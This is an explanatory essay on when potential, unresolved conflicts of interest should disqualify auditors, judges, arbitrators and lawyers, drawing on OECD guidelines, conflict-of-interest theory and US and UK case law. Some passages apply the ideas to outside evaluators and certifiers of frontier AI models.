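# Whether potential, unresolved conflicts of interest should disqualify auditors and evaluators

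## What a potential, unresolved conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that creates a risk that something other than the proper purpose of the work will sway a professional's judgment. Conflicts arise in every profession, but they are more serious for auditors, inspectors and evaluators, because the people who rely on their findings usually cannot check them. Courts, legislatures and professional bodies all regulate such ties, but they disagree about whether a tie should disqualify an assessor when there is no sign that it has affected the work. This disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, where a small number of outside organisations test the most capable models and some people want private bodies to verify what AI companies do.

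Suppose an inspector hopes for a job at the company under inspection, visits the site and reports little wrong. The report may be accurate, but nobody can show whether the inspector softened it. Inspectors do sometimes inspect companies they hope to work for. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General, in *Island Operating Company et al* (2010), found that a US offshore inspector had carried out four inspections of one company's platforms in June and July 2008 while negotiating a job there, which the inspector later accepted. We can ask whether inspections like those should count without holding any view on the inspector's honesty, and much of the theory of conflicts of interest is an attempt to explain why.

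### A risk and not an accusation

In *Commentary on Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board*, the philosopher Michael Davis says a person has a conflict of interest when their role is to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and some special connection, commitment or interest makes them less likely to judge correctly than they otherwise would. This doesn't require a bad motive. In another commentary, on *Taking a Position of Influence*, Davis discusses an engineer who sits on a university grant committee and has also applied for one of its grants. The engineer may mark rival proposals down without noticing, or mark them up in an effort to be fair. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis writes. If that is right, the harshness or mildness of a report doesn't show whether the inspector's judgment was distorted, since a conflict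 can bias it in either direction.

Medicine adopted its vocabulary for conflicts of interest from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as a patient's welfare, the validity of a study or the safety of a platform. A secondary interest is anything else the professional stands to gain, typically money, but also advancement, recognition or favours to friends. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes Thompson's definition of a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". Most secondary interests, such as wanting a better job, are legitimate. They become a problem only when they carry more weight in a professional decision than the primary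 interest does.

Thompson argues in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) that rules on conflicts of interest exist so that nobody has to investigate why a professional made a particular decision. A professional told of a conflict tends to take offence and point to their record, but Thompson replies that outsiders can almost never establish someone's motives, that trying to do so would be intrusive, and that decision-makers do not fully know their own motives. Judging the decision on its merits is little easier, because the people it affects often lack the expertise, and experts may find the error only after the damage. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine took the same position in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), which holds that finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation and not the person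 in it. The committee added that many professional decisions have plausible reasons on each side, so whether others accept the result may depend on whether they trust whoever made it.

This reasoning is strongest where the work is hard to repeat. If a second person can recount the inventory in an afternoon, it matters much less who counted it first. Thompson allows for this by treating conflicts as more or less severe, depending on how likely the secondary interest is to influence the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood rises with the value of the interest (relative to a normal income in that line of work), the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. For example, a job at the inspected company is worth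 a great deal to an inspector, and a missed fault on an oil platform can kill people. The conflict is much less severe if a colleague who isn't hoping for a job there re-inspects the platform a month later.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

The most widely used labels come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* date from 2003, and in March 2026 a report to the OECD Council found that they need no revision in the short to medium term (OECD, 2026). Under the guidelines, an official has an actual conflict when private interests could improperly influence the performance of official duties, even if the official behaves perfectly. A conflict is potential when the official has the private interest but does not yet have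 the relevant duty. For example, a parks official who owns shares in a drilling company has a potential conflict, which becomes actual when the government moves that official to offshore safety. A conflict is apparent when it looks as though private interests could improperly influence the official but in fact they could not. When a private interest has corrupted the work, the OECD prefers to speak of misconduct or abuse of office.

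The guidelines also mention that officials who negotiate a future job before leaving office are widely regarded as having a conflict of interest. So the offshore inspector had an actual conflict, in the OECD's sense, as soon as the job talks began, whatever the inspection reports contained.

Other writers' definitions differ in substance. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, written for officials in the Australian state of Victoria, counts a conflict as perceived whenever people could reasonably believe that private interests might influence public duties, and does not require the belief to be false. Slides from the OECD (2026) itself now also say that a reasonable observer could perceive a conflict "even if none exists". Michael McDonald, in *Ethics and Conflict of Interest*, includes appearance in his definition of every conflict, which requires an interest "sufficient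 to appear to influence" the objective exercise of official duties. For Davis, an appearance is merely an appearance if the person can dispel it by supplying more information, such as by showing that the supposed shareholding does not exist.

Thompson and the Institute of Medicine committee would drop the distinction between actual and perceived conflicts. They worry that it leads people to think there is no real conflict until someone has proved bias, which defeats the purpose of rules about risk. They also worry that a loose notion of appearance lets badly informed critics accuse anybody of a conflict. Both worries seem fair, but the labels are too well established in law to discard.

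American bankruptcy courts, for example, treat actual, potential and apparent conflicts differently. In a 2022 ruling on the bankruptcy of the Boy Scouts of America, reported by the American Bankruptcy Institute, a federal appeals judge explained the rules for lawyers who work for a bankrupt organisation. An actual conflict disqualifies a lawyer automatically, a potential conflict leaves the decision to the court's discretion, and the appearance of a conflict is not enough on its own to disqualify. The judge counted a conflict as actual when the facts suggest that the professional will likely be in a position to favour one interest over an impermissibly conflicting one. This test does not require proof that the lawyer has favoured anyone, although some courts in other fields call a conflict "actual" only if it has affected the work.

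For deciding whether to disqualify someone, a broader meaning of "potential" than the OECD's is more useful. A potential conflict is a tie that could sway an assessor's judgment but that nobody has shown to have done so. In an actual conflict, the competing interest already puts pressure on the assessor's work. An apparent conflict exists when circumstances would make a reasonable outsider doubt the assessor's impartiality, whether or not there is a real conflict. An inspector who idly hopes for a job with the company they inspect has a potential conflict. An inspector who is discussing salary with that company has an actual conflict or something close to it, though there may still be no evidence that they have become more lenient.

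### What would resolve it

A conflict stays unresolved until someone removes it, reduces it to an acceptable level, or validly agrees to let the work go ahead despite it.

The cleanest way to resolve a conflict of interest is to remove the tie. The OECD's options include selling the interest, placing it in a genuinely blind trust, and resigning from the private role or, as a last resort, the public one. This works well for shares but badly for the prospect of a future job, which an inspector cannot sell. The usual substitute is a cooling-off period, a set time someone must wait before moving between an assessor and the body it assesses. According to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, 75% of member countries had such rules for public officials in 2025, but only 14% tracked whether former ministers went into sectors they had regulated.

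Recusal means that the person keeps the post but takes no part in the affected decision. The OECD recommends it for conflicts that will seldom recur. Davis is less confident that it works, even in those cases. When the engineer on the grants committee leaves the room, the remaining members still know whose proposal they are judging, and they may favour a colleague or overcorrect against one.

Mitigation means reducing a conflict while the assessor stays on, for example by adding a second reviewer, an independent oversight body, or an internal barrier between teams. When the assessor is an organisation, recusing one employee also counts as mitigation. The law firm Sidley was advising the Boy Scouts on restructuring while another of its teams represented one of the Scouts' insurers in separate disputes. When the insurer objected, the firm put a formal ethics screen between the two teams, according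 to Justia's summary of *In re: Boy Scouts of America* (2022). Thompson warns that managing a conflict in such ways "turns into simply permitting" it unless independent oversight continues.

That leaves waiver, a decision by someone with authority to let the work proceed despite a known conflict. Davis explains that professional codes allow waivers because some conflicts are so trivial, and so burdensome to avoid, that the client is better off with the conflicted agent. One of his examples is a state licensing board for engineers whose members would accept travel and lodging, worth perhaps $500 each, from an engineering society. A waiver requires informed consent from the party on whose behalf the professional exercises judgment. Getting consent from the right party is awkward for auditors, because the company that hires and pays them can waive a conflict on its own behalf, but investors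 and the public also rely on the audit and have not been asked to consent.

Sources disagree about whether disclosure belongs on this list. McDonald calls it "one very good way" of dealing with a conflict, because people who know about the interest can be on their guard, though he thinks some situations call for stepping aside. The OECD tells governments to make clear to officials that declaring an interest "does not in itself resolve a conflict". Thompson thinks disclosure is often necessary but usually insufficient. Patients who learn of a doctor's financial tie may have no way to judge what it means and no other doctor to turn to, and some become more trusting when they should be wary. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research in which disclosure made advisers feel free to give more biased advice. Whether disclosure is enough probably depends on who receives it, since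 a regulator with the power to replace the assessor can act on it but a member of the public mostly can't. Disclosure alone therefore leaves a conflict unresolved unless the governing rule treats it as sufficient.

Many conflicts stay unresolved. In the OECD's 2026 figures, 97% of member countries had regulations that define conflicts of interest and require officials to manage them, but only 28% had advised officials on how to resolve a conflict within twelve months of detecting one.

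### The legal vocabulary

To disqualify assessors is to bar them from a task or, if the task is complete, to cancel the result. Much depends on who must prove what. If the challenger must prove bias, most challenges will fail for the reasons Thompson gives, but if the challenger must prove only that the tie exists, many will succeed. Even then, the challenge must be specific. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused one motion to disqualify because it alleged cause "in the most general way" and did not show how the facts amounted to cause. The lawyers had represented several parties one after another, not at the same time.

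Lawyers use "prejudice" to mean harm to the outcome of a case. Under a rule of presumed prejudice, a court treats that harm as established once the challenger has shown the conflict. Without the presumption, the challenger must also show that the conflict caused that harm.

The stakes also depend on timing. A preventive rule applies before the work starts, when replacing the inspector may take no more than a phone call, whereas a later remedy has to undo something. The OECD lists the retroactive cancellation of affected decisions and tainted contracts among the available measures, but cancellation also hurts people who relied on the result in good faith. In the Boy Scouts case, the firm's work had not prejudiced the insurer, while losing the firm would have set the Scouts back badly, so the courts declined to impose what they regarded as a drastic remedy. Someone can therefore consistently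 want strict rules at the start of an assessment and more leniency at the end.

### Auditing, evaluating and certifying

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, in AI more than elsewhere. An evaluation measures what a system can do or how it behaves under given conditions, and need not end in a pass or a fail. An audit compares claims or conduct with stated criteria and reports whether they match. Certification adds a formal declaration that a thing meets a requirement. A regulator, customer or insurer may then act on that declaration without looking at the underlying work.

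The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, set out the case for outsiders in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). Companies that assess themselves have better access to the relevant material, and NTIA judged that their methods were then more mature than those of independent evaluators. But these companies may also go easier on themselves. One engineering body told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software would be "a clear conflict of interest". Using an outsider removes that conflict but can introduce a smaller one if the outsider wants the developer's money, its goodwill or a job there.

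Evaluators might one day certify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a certificate could mean at least three different things. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, describes evaluators who test what models are capable of, others who look for bad behaviour such as lying, and others who assess a company's safety protocols. A certificate could be a judgment about the model itself, for example that it will not help a novice build a biological weapon, a judgment that the company's safety plan is adequate, or a statement only that the company did what its plan required.

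How much a conflict of interest matters in each case depends chiefly on what Thompson calls discretion. Checking compliance with a written plan is closest to ordinary auditing, where many questions have a yes or no answer and a second auditor could recheck the records. Judging whether the plan is good enough leaves far more room for opinion. Judging the model also leaves a great deal, since evaluators told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test. A certifier who hopes for further work from the developer therefore has the most room to be lenient, knowingly or not, where leniency is hardest for an outsider to detect. Compliance is the easiest of the three to check, but a company can honestly earn a compliance certificate by following a weak plan.

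## Judges and arbitrators: removal for the risk of bias

Courts apply their strictest conflict rules to judges. In England and the United States, a party who wants to remove a judge must show that the judge has a certain kind of tie, but not that it influenced the judge. A similar but looser rule covers arbitrators, the private decision-makers that parties to a contract can choose instead of a court. Most of the disagreement is about how strong the tie must be and what to do if it is discovered only after the decision.

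### A stake in the result

The English rule disqualifying judges with a financial interest in a case grew out of *William Dimes, Appellant* (1852), better known as *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal*. Dimes, lord of the manor of Rickmansworth, claimed a strip of land under the canal and obstructed the canal after winning possession in one court. The canal company sued in another court, where the Vice-Chancellor ruled for it and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, affirmed the order. Dimes did not know that Cottenham owned several thousand pounds' worth of the company's shares. The House of Lords reversed Cottenham's decree because of the shares, although Lord Campbell remarked that nobody could suppose they had influenced Cottenham. Dimes still lost, because the lords upheld the Vice-Chancellor's order, which Cottenham's interest had not tainted.

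*R v Sussex Justices* (1924) extended the principle beyond money. Magistrates had convicted a driver named McCarthy of dangerous driving after a collision. Their acting clerk, who withdrew with them while they deliberated, belonged to a firm of solicitors that was claiming damages from McCarthy over the same collision. The High Court accepted the magistrates' sworn statement that they had not consulted the clerk, but still quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, said that justice must be done and must be seen to be done.

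The leading American case dates from Prohibition. North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, ran what residents called "the liquor court", in which the mayor tried offences from across a county of more than half a million people. Mayor Pugh convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal. Between May and December 1923 these payments came to $696.35, about $100 a month on top of his salary.

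In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a mayor violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, by trying a case in which he would be paid $12 only if he convicted the defendant. The Court accepted that some mayors would not let $12 affect their judgment, but it asked whether the arrangement offered a "possible temptation" for an ordinary person acting as judge to convict on too little evidence. A defendant can meet that test without any evidence about the particular mayor. The Court allowed an exception for sums too small to matter, but decided that $12 was not too small. The old common law was stricter, and even the slightest financial interest could invalidate a decision.

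The mayor of another Ohio village fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences. The mayor kept none of the money but was responsible for the village's finances, and the mayor's court supplied between 37% and 51% of village revenue in every year from 1964 to 1968. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court found the same possible temptation and reversed the conviction. A judge's fixed salary is therefore no defence if the institution the judge runs depends on the fines.

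Ohio also argued that the driver could have had an entirely new trial in a different court. The justices replied that people are entitled to a neutral judge the first time. They distinguished a 1928 case involving the mayor of Xenia, whose link to city finances was too remote because the mayor was one of five commissioners and had little executive power. Justice White dissented, arguing that a blanket rule assumes mayors will break their oaths often enough to justify banning them all. White preferred to decide case by case.

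### An arbitrator's undisclosed customer

In Puerto Rico, the painting subcontractor Commonwealth Coatings claimed money for a job from the companies that had guaranteed the main contractor's obligations. The contract required three arbitrators to decide such disputes. Each side picked one, and those two picked the third, an engineer named Capacete, who was supposed to be neutral. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Commonwealth Coatings Corporation v. Continental Casualty Company* (1967) reports that Capacete was the majority owner of an engineering firm and that the main contractor was one of its customers. The contractor had paid the firm about $12,000 over four or five years, some of it for work on the projects in dispute, though the two had not done business for about a year before the arbitration. Nobody told the subcontractor any of this until the arbitrators had unanimously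 ruled against it.

The subcontractor did not claim that Capacete was biased. Two lower courts let the award stand, but six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices set it aside in *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968). The federal arbitration statute lets a court cancel an award for "evident partiality", and Justice Black read those words to cover this kind of undisclosed business tie. He wrote that a tribunal must avoid "even the appearance of bias". Black considered it irrelevant that the fees were a very small part of Capacete's income, since *Tumey* had condemned the slightest financial interest. (*Tumey* attributed that rule to the common law, and its own rule was slightly less strict.) Black also thought courts should be more careful about arbitrators than about judges, because arbitrators decide both the law and the facts and their decisions cannot be appealed.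 Thompson's account of severity, which depends on discretion and independent review, supports the same conclusion.

Justice White, joined by Justice Marshall, signed Black's opinion but added remarks in tension with it. White said the Court was not holding arbitrators to the standards of judges, since arbitrators are often effective because they work in the trade. He wrote that a business relationship does not automatically disqualify an arbitrator if both parties know about it in advance or if it is trivial, even if undisclosed. But an arbitrator must disclose a substantial interest in a firm that has done more than trivial business with a party. White reasoned that the parties can accept or reject the arbitrator before the hearing, whereas afterwards a disgruntled loser can use the relationship as a pretext for challenging the award.

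Justice Fortas, in dissent, would have treated non-disclosure as initial evidence of partiality that the other side could rebut. He thought it had been rebutted in this case. Everyone agreed that Capacete had been fair, and the subcontractor's lawyer, a personal friend of Capacete, admitted that he probably would not have objected had he known of the undisclosed relationship.

American appeals courts still disagree about which opinion to follow. Black's was published as the opinion of the Court, but White's narrows it so much that many judges count only four votes for the appearance standard. The federal appeals court in New York took that view in *Morelite* (1984) and required facts from which a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator was partial to one side. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, requires only a reasonable impression of partiality. In *Monster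 Energy v. City Beverages* (2019), it cancelled an award because the arbitrator had not disclosed that he owned a share of JAMS, the company that administered the arbitration. JAMS had handled 97 arbitrations for Monster in the previous five years. A court's choice of test can therefore determine whether an assessor's interest in keeping a repeat customer is enough to undo the result.

### A general test and a fixed list

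Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, printed with *Oaths of justices and judges*, requires federal judges to step aside from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". This general rule is the reasonable-observer test in statutory form. Before 1974, the law left much of the question to the judge's own opinion. The section also lists specific grounds for disqualification, such as having worked on the dispute as a lawyer, having a close relative in the case, or knowing of a financial interest in a party. It defines a financial interest as ownership "however small", with exceptions for holdings such as mutual funds that the judge does not manage.

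The list can produce odd results. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* describes the case of Judge Barbier, who presided over litigation about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill while holding debentures, which are loans to a company that pay interest. An appeals court ruled that these did not require him to step aside, but a single share in Halliburton or Transocean would have. Someone who lends a company a large sum may well care more about its fortunes than someone who owns one share. However, a judge can check a list of shareholdings in minutes and get the same answer as everyone else.

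The parties can waive a problem that arises only under the general test, once the judge has fully disclosed it on the record, but they cannot waive a ground on the list. A White House memorandum on the 1974 bill noted that this was stricter than the existing canon of judicial ethics, which would have let parties waive disqualification for financial interest or kinship. However, a judge who discovers a financial interest in a party after spending substantial time on the case may avoid disqualification by selling the interest, unless the outcome could substantially affect it.

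Another difference is that the financial ground on the list applies only if the judge knows of the interest. Judge Robert Collins of Louisiana had forgotten about one. He was a trustee of Loyola University, which was negotiating to sell land to John Liljeberg for a hospital. The project depended on a state certificate, and Collins was hearing a dispute over who owned the company that held it. He attended a trustees' meeting about the project a few weeks before the January 1982 trial, ruled for Liljeberg in March, and learned of the university's interest again eight days after entering judgment. The other side still had time to ask for a new trial, but Collins said nothing. The university agreed to sell 80 acres for $6,694,000.

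The losing company learned of the tie ten months after an appeals court had affirmed the judgment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp* (1988), five justices held that Collins had violated the general test even while he had forgotten the tie, because a reasonable person would expect a trustee to remember it. They then considered separately whether to undo the judgment, weighing the risk of injustice to these parties, the risk of injustice in other cases if they refused, and the risk to public confidence in the courts. All three favoured a new trial. Collins had kept silent when he could easily have disclosed the tie, a new trial might encourage other judges to check their interests, and neither Liljeberg nor the university had shown special hardship from relying on the first judgment.

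The majority acknowledged that some violations by busy judges would be harmless and would need no drastic remedy. So although a breach of section 455 can be established without proof of bias, it does not automatically cancel a finished judgment.

### When the risk itself is unconstitutional

The Constitution requires less of judges than section 455 does, but it also binds state courts. In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against the A. T. Massey Coal Company. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin unseat a judge on the state's highest court. Only $1,000 of this went to Benjamin's campaign committee, while almost $2.5 million went to a political group and the rest paid for mailings and advertisements. Blankenship spent three times as much as Benjamin's own committee did. Benjamin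 won with 53.3% of the vote, refused three requests to step aside from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy did not question Benjamin's sincerity or decide whether he had actually been biased. Benjamin had examined his motives and found nothing improper, but Kennedy observed that judges can misread their own motives and that others cannot easily check them. This is close to Davis's reason for distrusting an assessor's self-examination. The Court therefore held that the Constitution requires a judge to withdraw when the "probability of actual bias" is too high to tolerate. Kennedy considered the size of Blankenship's spending relative to the rest of the campaign, its apparent effect on the election, and how foreseeable the appeal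 was. Caperton did not have to prove that the money had won the election.

Chief Justice Roberts objected that nobody could administer the *Caperton* test. He listed forty questions it left open, including how much money is too much, how long the probability of bias lasts, whether it matters if the judge has ruled against the supporter in other cases, and whether close friendship now counts. Before *Caperton*, as he read the cases, the Constitution disqualified judges only for a financial interest or in certain trials for contempt of court. He predicted that litigants would accuse judges of bias more often, with or without grounds, and that public confidence would suffer. He also recalled a 1989 ruling on double punishment that the Court had described as a rule "for the rare case" and abandoned as unworkable eight years later.

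Kennedy answered that these facts were extreme, and that *Ward* and similar decisions had not led to a flood of motions. Dorf on Law's *Recusal and Due Process* (2009) describes many of the forty questions as suitable for a law school exam but leaves open whether they support Roberts's argument. They seem to prove less than Roberts wanted, because almost every state already had a code that told judges to avoid the appearance of impropriety, which raises many of the same questions. Roberts did not object to states adopting such rules. He objected mainly to turning a vague standard into a constitutional right. Still, someone drafting rules for a new kind of assessor could take the forty questions as a reason to write down as many answers as possible in advance.

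Disqualifying a judge still does not require proof of actual bias. In *Rippo v. Baker* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court sent a death penalty case back to Nevada because the state's courts had looked for evidence of actual bias when they should have assessed how great the risk of bias was.

A year earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) had applied *Caperton* to a tie that involved no money. Ronald Castille, as district attorney of Philadelphia, had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania and Williams was challenging his sentence, arguing that the trial prosecutor had suppressed evidence. Castille refused to step aside and joined his court in reinstating the death sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a former prosecutor may not judge a case after "significant,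 personal involvement" in a critical decision about it. It relied on *In re Murchison* (1955), which overturned the convictions of two witnesses because the judge who tried them had also charged them. In *Williams*, the Court worried that Castille would want to vindicate his earlier decision, perhaps without realising it.

Pennsylvania replied that Castille's vote had changed nothing, because none of the other judges had dissented. The Court called the violation a structural error, meaning one so basic that a court grants relief without asking whether it affected the outcome. As SCOTUSblog explained, the Court reasoned that judges persuade one another in confidential deliberations, so a vote count cannot show how much influence one of them had. Pennsylvania also pointed out that colleagues who had already heard Castille's views might carry them into a rehearing. The justices accepted that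 a rehearing might not fully cure the problem but ordered one anyway. *Liljeberg* allows a judge's breach of the statute to be treated as harmless, but *Williams* is stricter and rules this out when the failure to step aside violates the Constitution.

### Britain's fair-minded observer

English law still disqualifies a judge automatically for a financial interest in the case. In 1999 the House of Lords extended this rule to a judge's interest in promoting a cause, when it set aside its own ruling on the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, was a director of a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had joined the case against Pinochet. For other ties, the courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias.

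That wording comes from *Porter v Magill* (2001), in which an auditor was accused of bias. John Magill had investigated Westminster City Council for selling homes in marginal wards to people thought likely to vote Conservative. He announced provisional findings at a televised press conference, then held the council's leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and others liable for the council's losses. The House of Lords restored a liability of more than £26 million. The judges criticised the press conference but did not think an informed observer would see a real possibility that Magill had closed his mind. *Porter* shows that this observer is meant to be less easily alarmed than a casual spectator.

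*Halliburton v Chubb* (2020) also arose from the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Slaughter and May's *Halliburton v Chubb* calls it the leading English judgment on arbitrator conflicts. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), Halliburton had provided cementing services to BP in the Gulf of Mexico and held liability insurance with Chubb. When the two companies had a dispute over the policy, the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison to chair the arbitration. Rokison then accepted appointments in two other arbitrations about the same disaster, one at Chubb's request, without telling Halliburton. Chubb could therefore present arguments and evidence to Rokison in a case that Halliburton knew nothing about.

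The UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to remove Rokison. According to IISTL's *The Deepwater Horizon liability insurance case* (2020), it held that disclosing such appointments is a legal duty for arbitrators, not just good practice. Rokison had breached that duty, but the law on disclosure had been unclear at the time, and the later cases overlapped little with Halliburton's. Building Law Monthly's *Arbitrations, multiple references and apparent bias* notes that the observer also judges by the facts known when the first court heard the challenge. By then Rokison had given an explanation. An English arbitrator can therefore breach the duty to disclose and remain in place, whereas Black's opinion in *Commonwealth Coatings* came close to making non-disclosure decisive. Parliament has since put the duty into the Arbitration Act 2025, which took effect in August 2025, and extended it to circumstances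 that an arbitrator ought reasonably to know about.

International arbitration has written answers to many of Roberts's questions. The International Bar Association's guidelines, revised in 2024, sort common situations into coloured lists. The most serious ties, such as being a director of a party or having a significant financial interest in one, are on a non-waivable red list. A waivable red list includes having advised a party on the dispute, and an arbitrator with a tie on this list may serve only if all the parties know of the conflict and expressly agree. The orange list covers ties that might raise doubts, such as two or more appointments by the same party within three years. An arbitrator must disclose these, and a party that does not object within thirty days accepts them. Ties on the green list need no disclosure. The guidelines are binding only if the parties adopt them, and hard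 cases still require judgment, but an arbitrator can use them to decide what to do about most ties before anyone has spent money on a hearing.

### Where the strict rule stops

Courts presume that adjudicators are honest. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and then proposed to decide whether to suspend the doctor's licence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that combining the two roles did not by itself violate due process. To overcome the Court's "presumption of honesty and integrity", a challenger must show that, given ordinary human psychology, the arrangement poses too great a risk of bias. *Caperton* and *Williams* both borrowed this risk test. A challenger still doesn't have to prove actual bias, but suspicion alone is not enough, and an assessor is not disqualified just for having formed a provisional view.

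A second limit is the rule of necessity, under which a conflicted judge may decide a case if every possible judge has the same conflict. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over pay increases that Congress had cancelled. Every federal judge had a financial interest, so the justices heard the case and held that section 455 had not abolished the rule. The lords' reasoning in *Dimes* was somewhat similar. No appeal could reach them until the Lord Chancellor had formally enrolled the Vice-Chancellor's decree, and they treated the enrolment as valid despite Cottenham's shares. The rule covers only cases that nobody without the conflict can decide, and it does not excuse choosing a conflicted judge because the alternatives are slower or less expert.

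The strict rule also weakens for officials who enforce the law without deciding cases. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the US Department of Labor had penalised a restaurant company for breaking child labour laws. The penalties helped reimburse the office that imposed them, somewhat like the arrangement in Ohio's village courts. But the company could contest a penalty before an independent administrative judge, the money made up less than 1% of the office's budget, and no official's salary depended on it. The Supreme Court held that the standards of *Tumey* and *Ward* do not apply to officials who act like prosecutors, because society expects prosecutors to be zealous, though it warned that a strong enough personal or financial interest could still be unconstitutional. Inspectors and certifiers, including anyone who might certify an AI model, are not clearly prosecutors or judges. An inspector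 whose findings go to a neutral tribunal resembles the labour officials, but one whose certificate settles the matter acts more like a judge.

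## Lawyers in criminal cases: when harm is presumed and when it must be proved

A defence lawyer is supposed to take the client's side, so a conflict arises when the lawyer also owes loyalty to someone whose interests differ from the client's, most often another defendant in the same case. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees accused people the assistance of a lawyer, and the Supreme Court reads it as protecting them from lawyers with divided loyalties. Its case law separates potential from actual conflicts more explicitly than the law on judges does, and what the defendant must prove depends on when the problem came up and who raised it.

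### One lawyer for three defendants

In June 1975 three men robbed a restaurant in Little Rock, Arkansas, and raped two of its employees. The police arrested Holloway, Welch and Campbell, and the trial court appointed one public defender to represent all three. Three weeks before the trial, the defender asked for separate lawyers because of a possible conflict of interest. He asked again just before jury selection, explaining that he had confidential information from his clients and could not cross-examine any who testified. The judge refused both times. When all three decided to testify, the judge told the defender to let each man tell his story without asking questions. Welch told the jury that he had no speech ready and had expected to answer questions. The jury convicted all three.

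The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the record showed neither an actual conflict nor any harm. In *Holloway v. Arkansas* (1978), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse. Chief Justice Burger explained that the harm lies in what the lawyer refrains from doing. According to the police, Campbell had confessed to standing lookout with a rifle but denied taking part in the rapes. A lawyer of his own might have offered prosecutors his testimony in return for a lighter charge. The shared lawyer could hardly make that offer, because the testimony would hurt his other two clients, and the transcript would not show that he had passed it up. At sentencing, a shared lawyer also cannot argue that one client was less to blame without making another look worse.

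Burger concluded that measuring this harm would require an appeals court to engage in "unguided speculation". The appeals court must therefore presume prejudice and reverse automatically if a defence lawyer objects in time to representing several defendants and the judge neither appoints separate lawyers nor checks whether the risk of a conflict is remote. The U.S. Supreme Court traced this presumption partly to *Tumey*. The defendants do not have to prove that their interests diverged. The Court was willing to rely on the lawyer's word because lawyers are best placed to see such a conflict, must report it, and risk serious penalties if they lie to a judge. They also may not be able to say much more without revealing their clients' secrets.

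Justice Powell, dissenting, agreed that the judge should have held a proper hearing. But he would have upheld the convictions if the state showed that a conflict or harm was improbable, and he thought it had. Campbell and Welch were half-brothers with the same alibi, so Powell doubted that separate lawyers could have built separate defences. He also feared that lawyers would now get separate counsel merely by asking, which would cause delays and disrupt public defenders' offices. His analysis of the evidence deals with the trial, so it doesn't address Burger's point about the plea bargain.

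### When nobody objects

Two years later, Powell wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980). Prosecutors had charged John Sullivan and two other men with murdering a union official and his companion in Philadelphia. Sullivan could not afford a lawyer, so he accepted the two his co-defendants had hired. He was tried first. The evidence was circumstantial and came mainly from a janitor, and the defence called no witnesses. The jury convicted Sullivan and set his sentence at life imprisonment, but the other two men were later acquitted.

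Nobody had objected to the arrangement. At a later hearing one of the lawyers, Peruto, testified that he had not wanted to expose defence witnesses before the other two trials. His colleague DiBona said he had encouraged Sullivan to testify. Other evidence suggested that Sullivan preferred not to because cross-examination might have revealed an affair. A federal appeals court granted relief because a conflict was possible.

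The Supreme Court held that a possible conflict is not enough to overturn a conviction. A defendant who did not object at trial must show that an actual conflict adversely affected the lawyer's performance. If the defendant shows this, the court presumes prejudice, so the defendant need not prove that the outcome would have been different. Powell reasoned that almost every shared defence involves a possible conflict, so overturning convictions for that reason would in effect forbid defendants to share a lawyer, even when a united defence would serve them best. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to weigh the lawyers' conflicting testimony.

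Justice Marshall would have reversed for any actual conflict, whether or not the defendant could show an effect. He distinguished possible from actual conflicts more carefully than the majority did. A conflict is possible if the clients' interests may diverge at some point and place the lawyer under inconsistent duties. It is actual if those interests do diverge, during the representation, on a material issue or course of action. Marshall thought that asking what the lawyer would have done without the conflict was "incurably speculative". He added that few lawyers would testify, as Peruto had, that concern for another client had influenced them. This is a serious weakness in the majority's test, because the lawyer is usually both the best witness to a conflict's effect and the person with the most reason to deny it.

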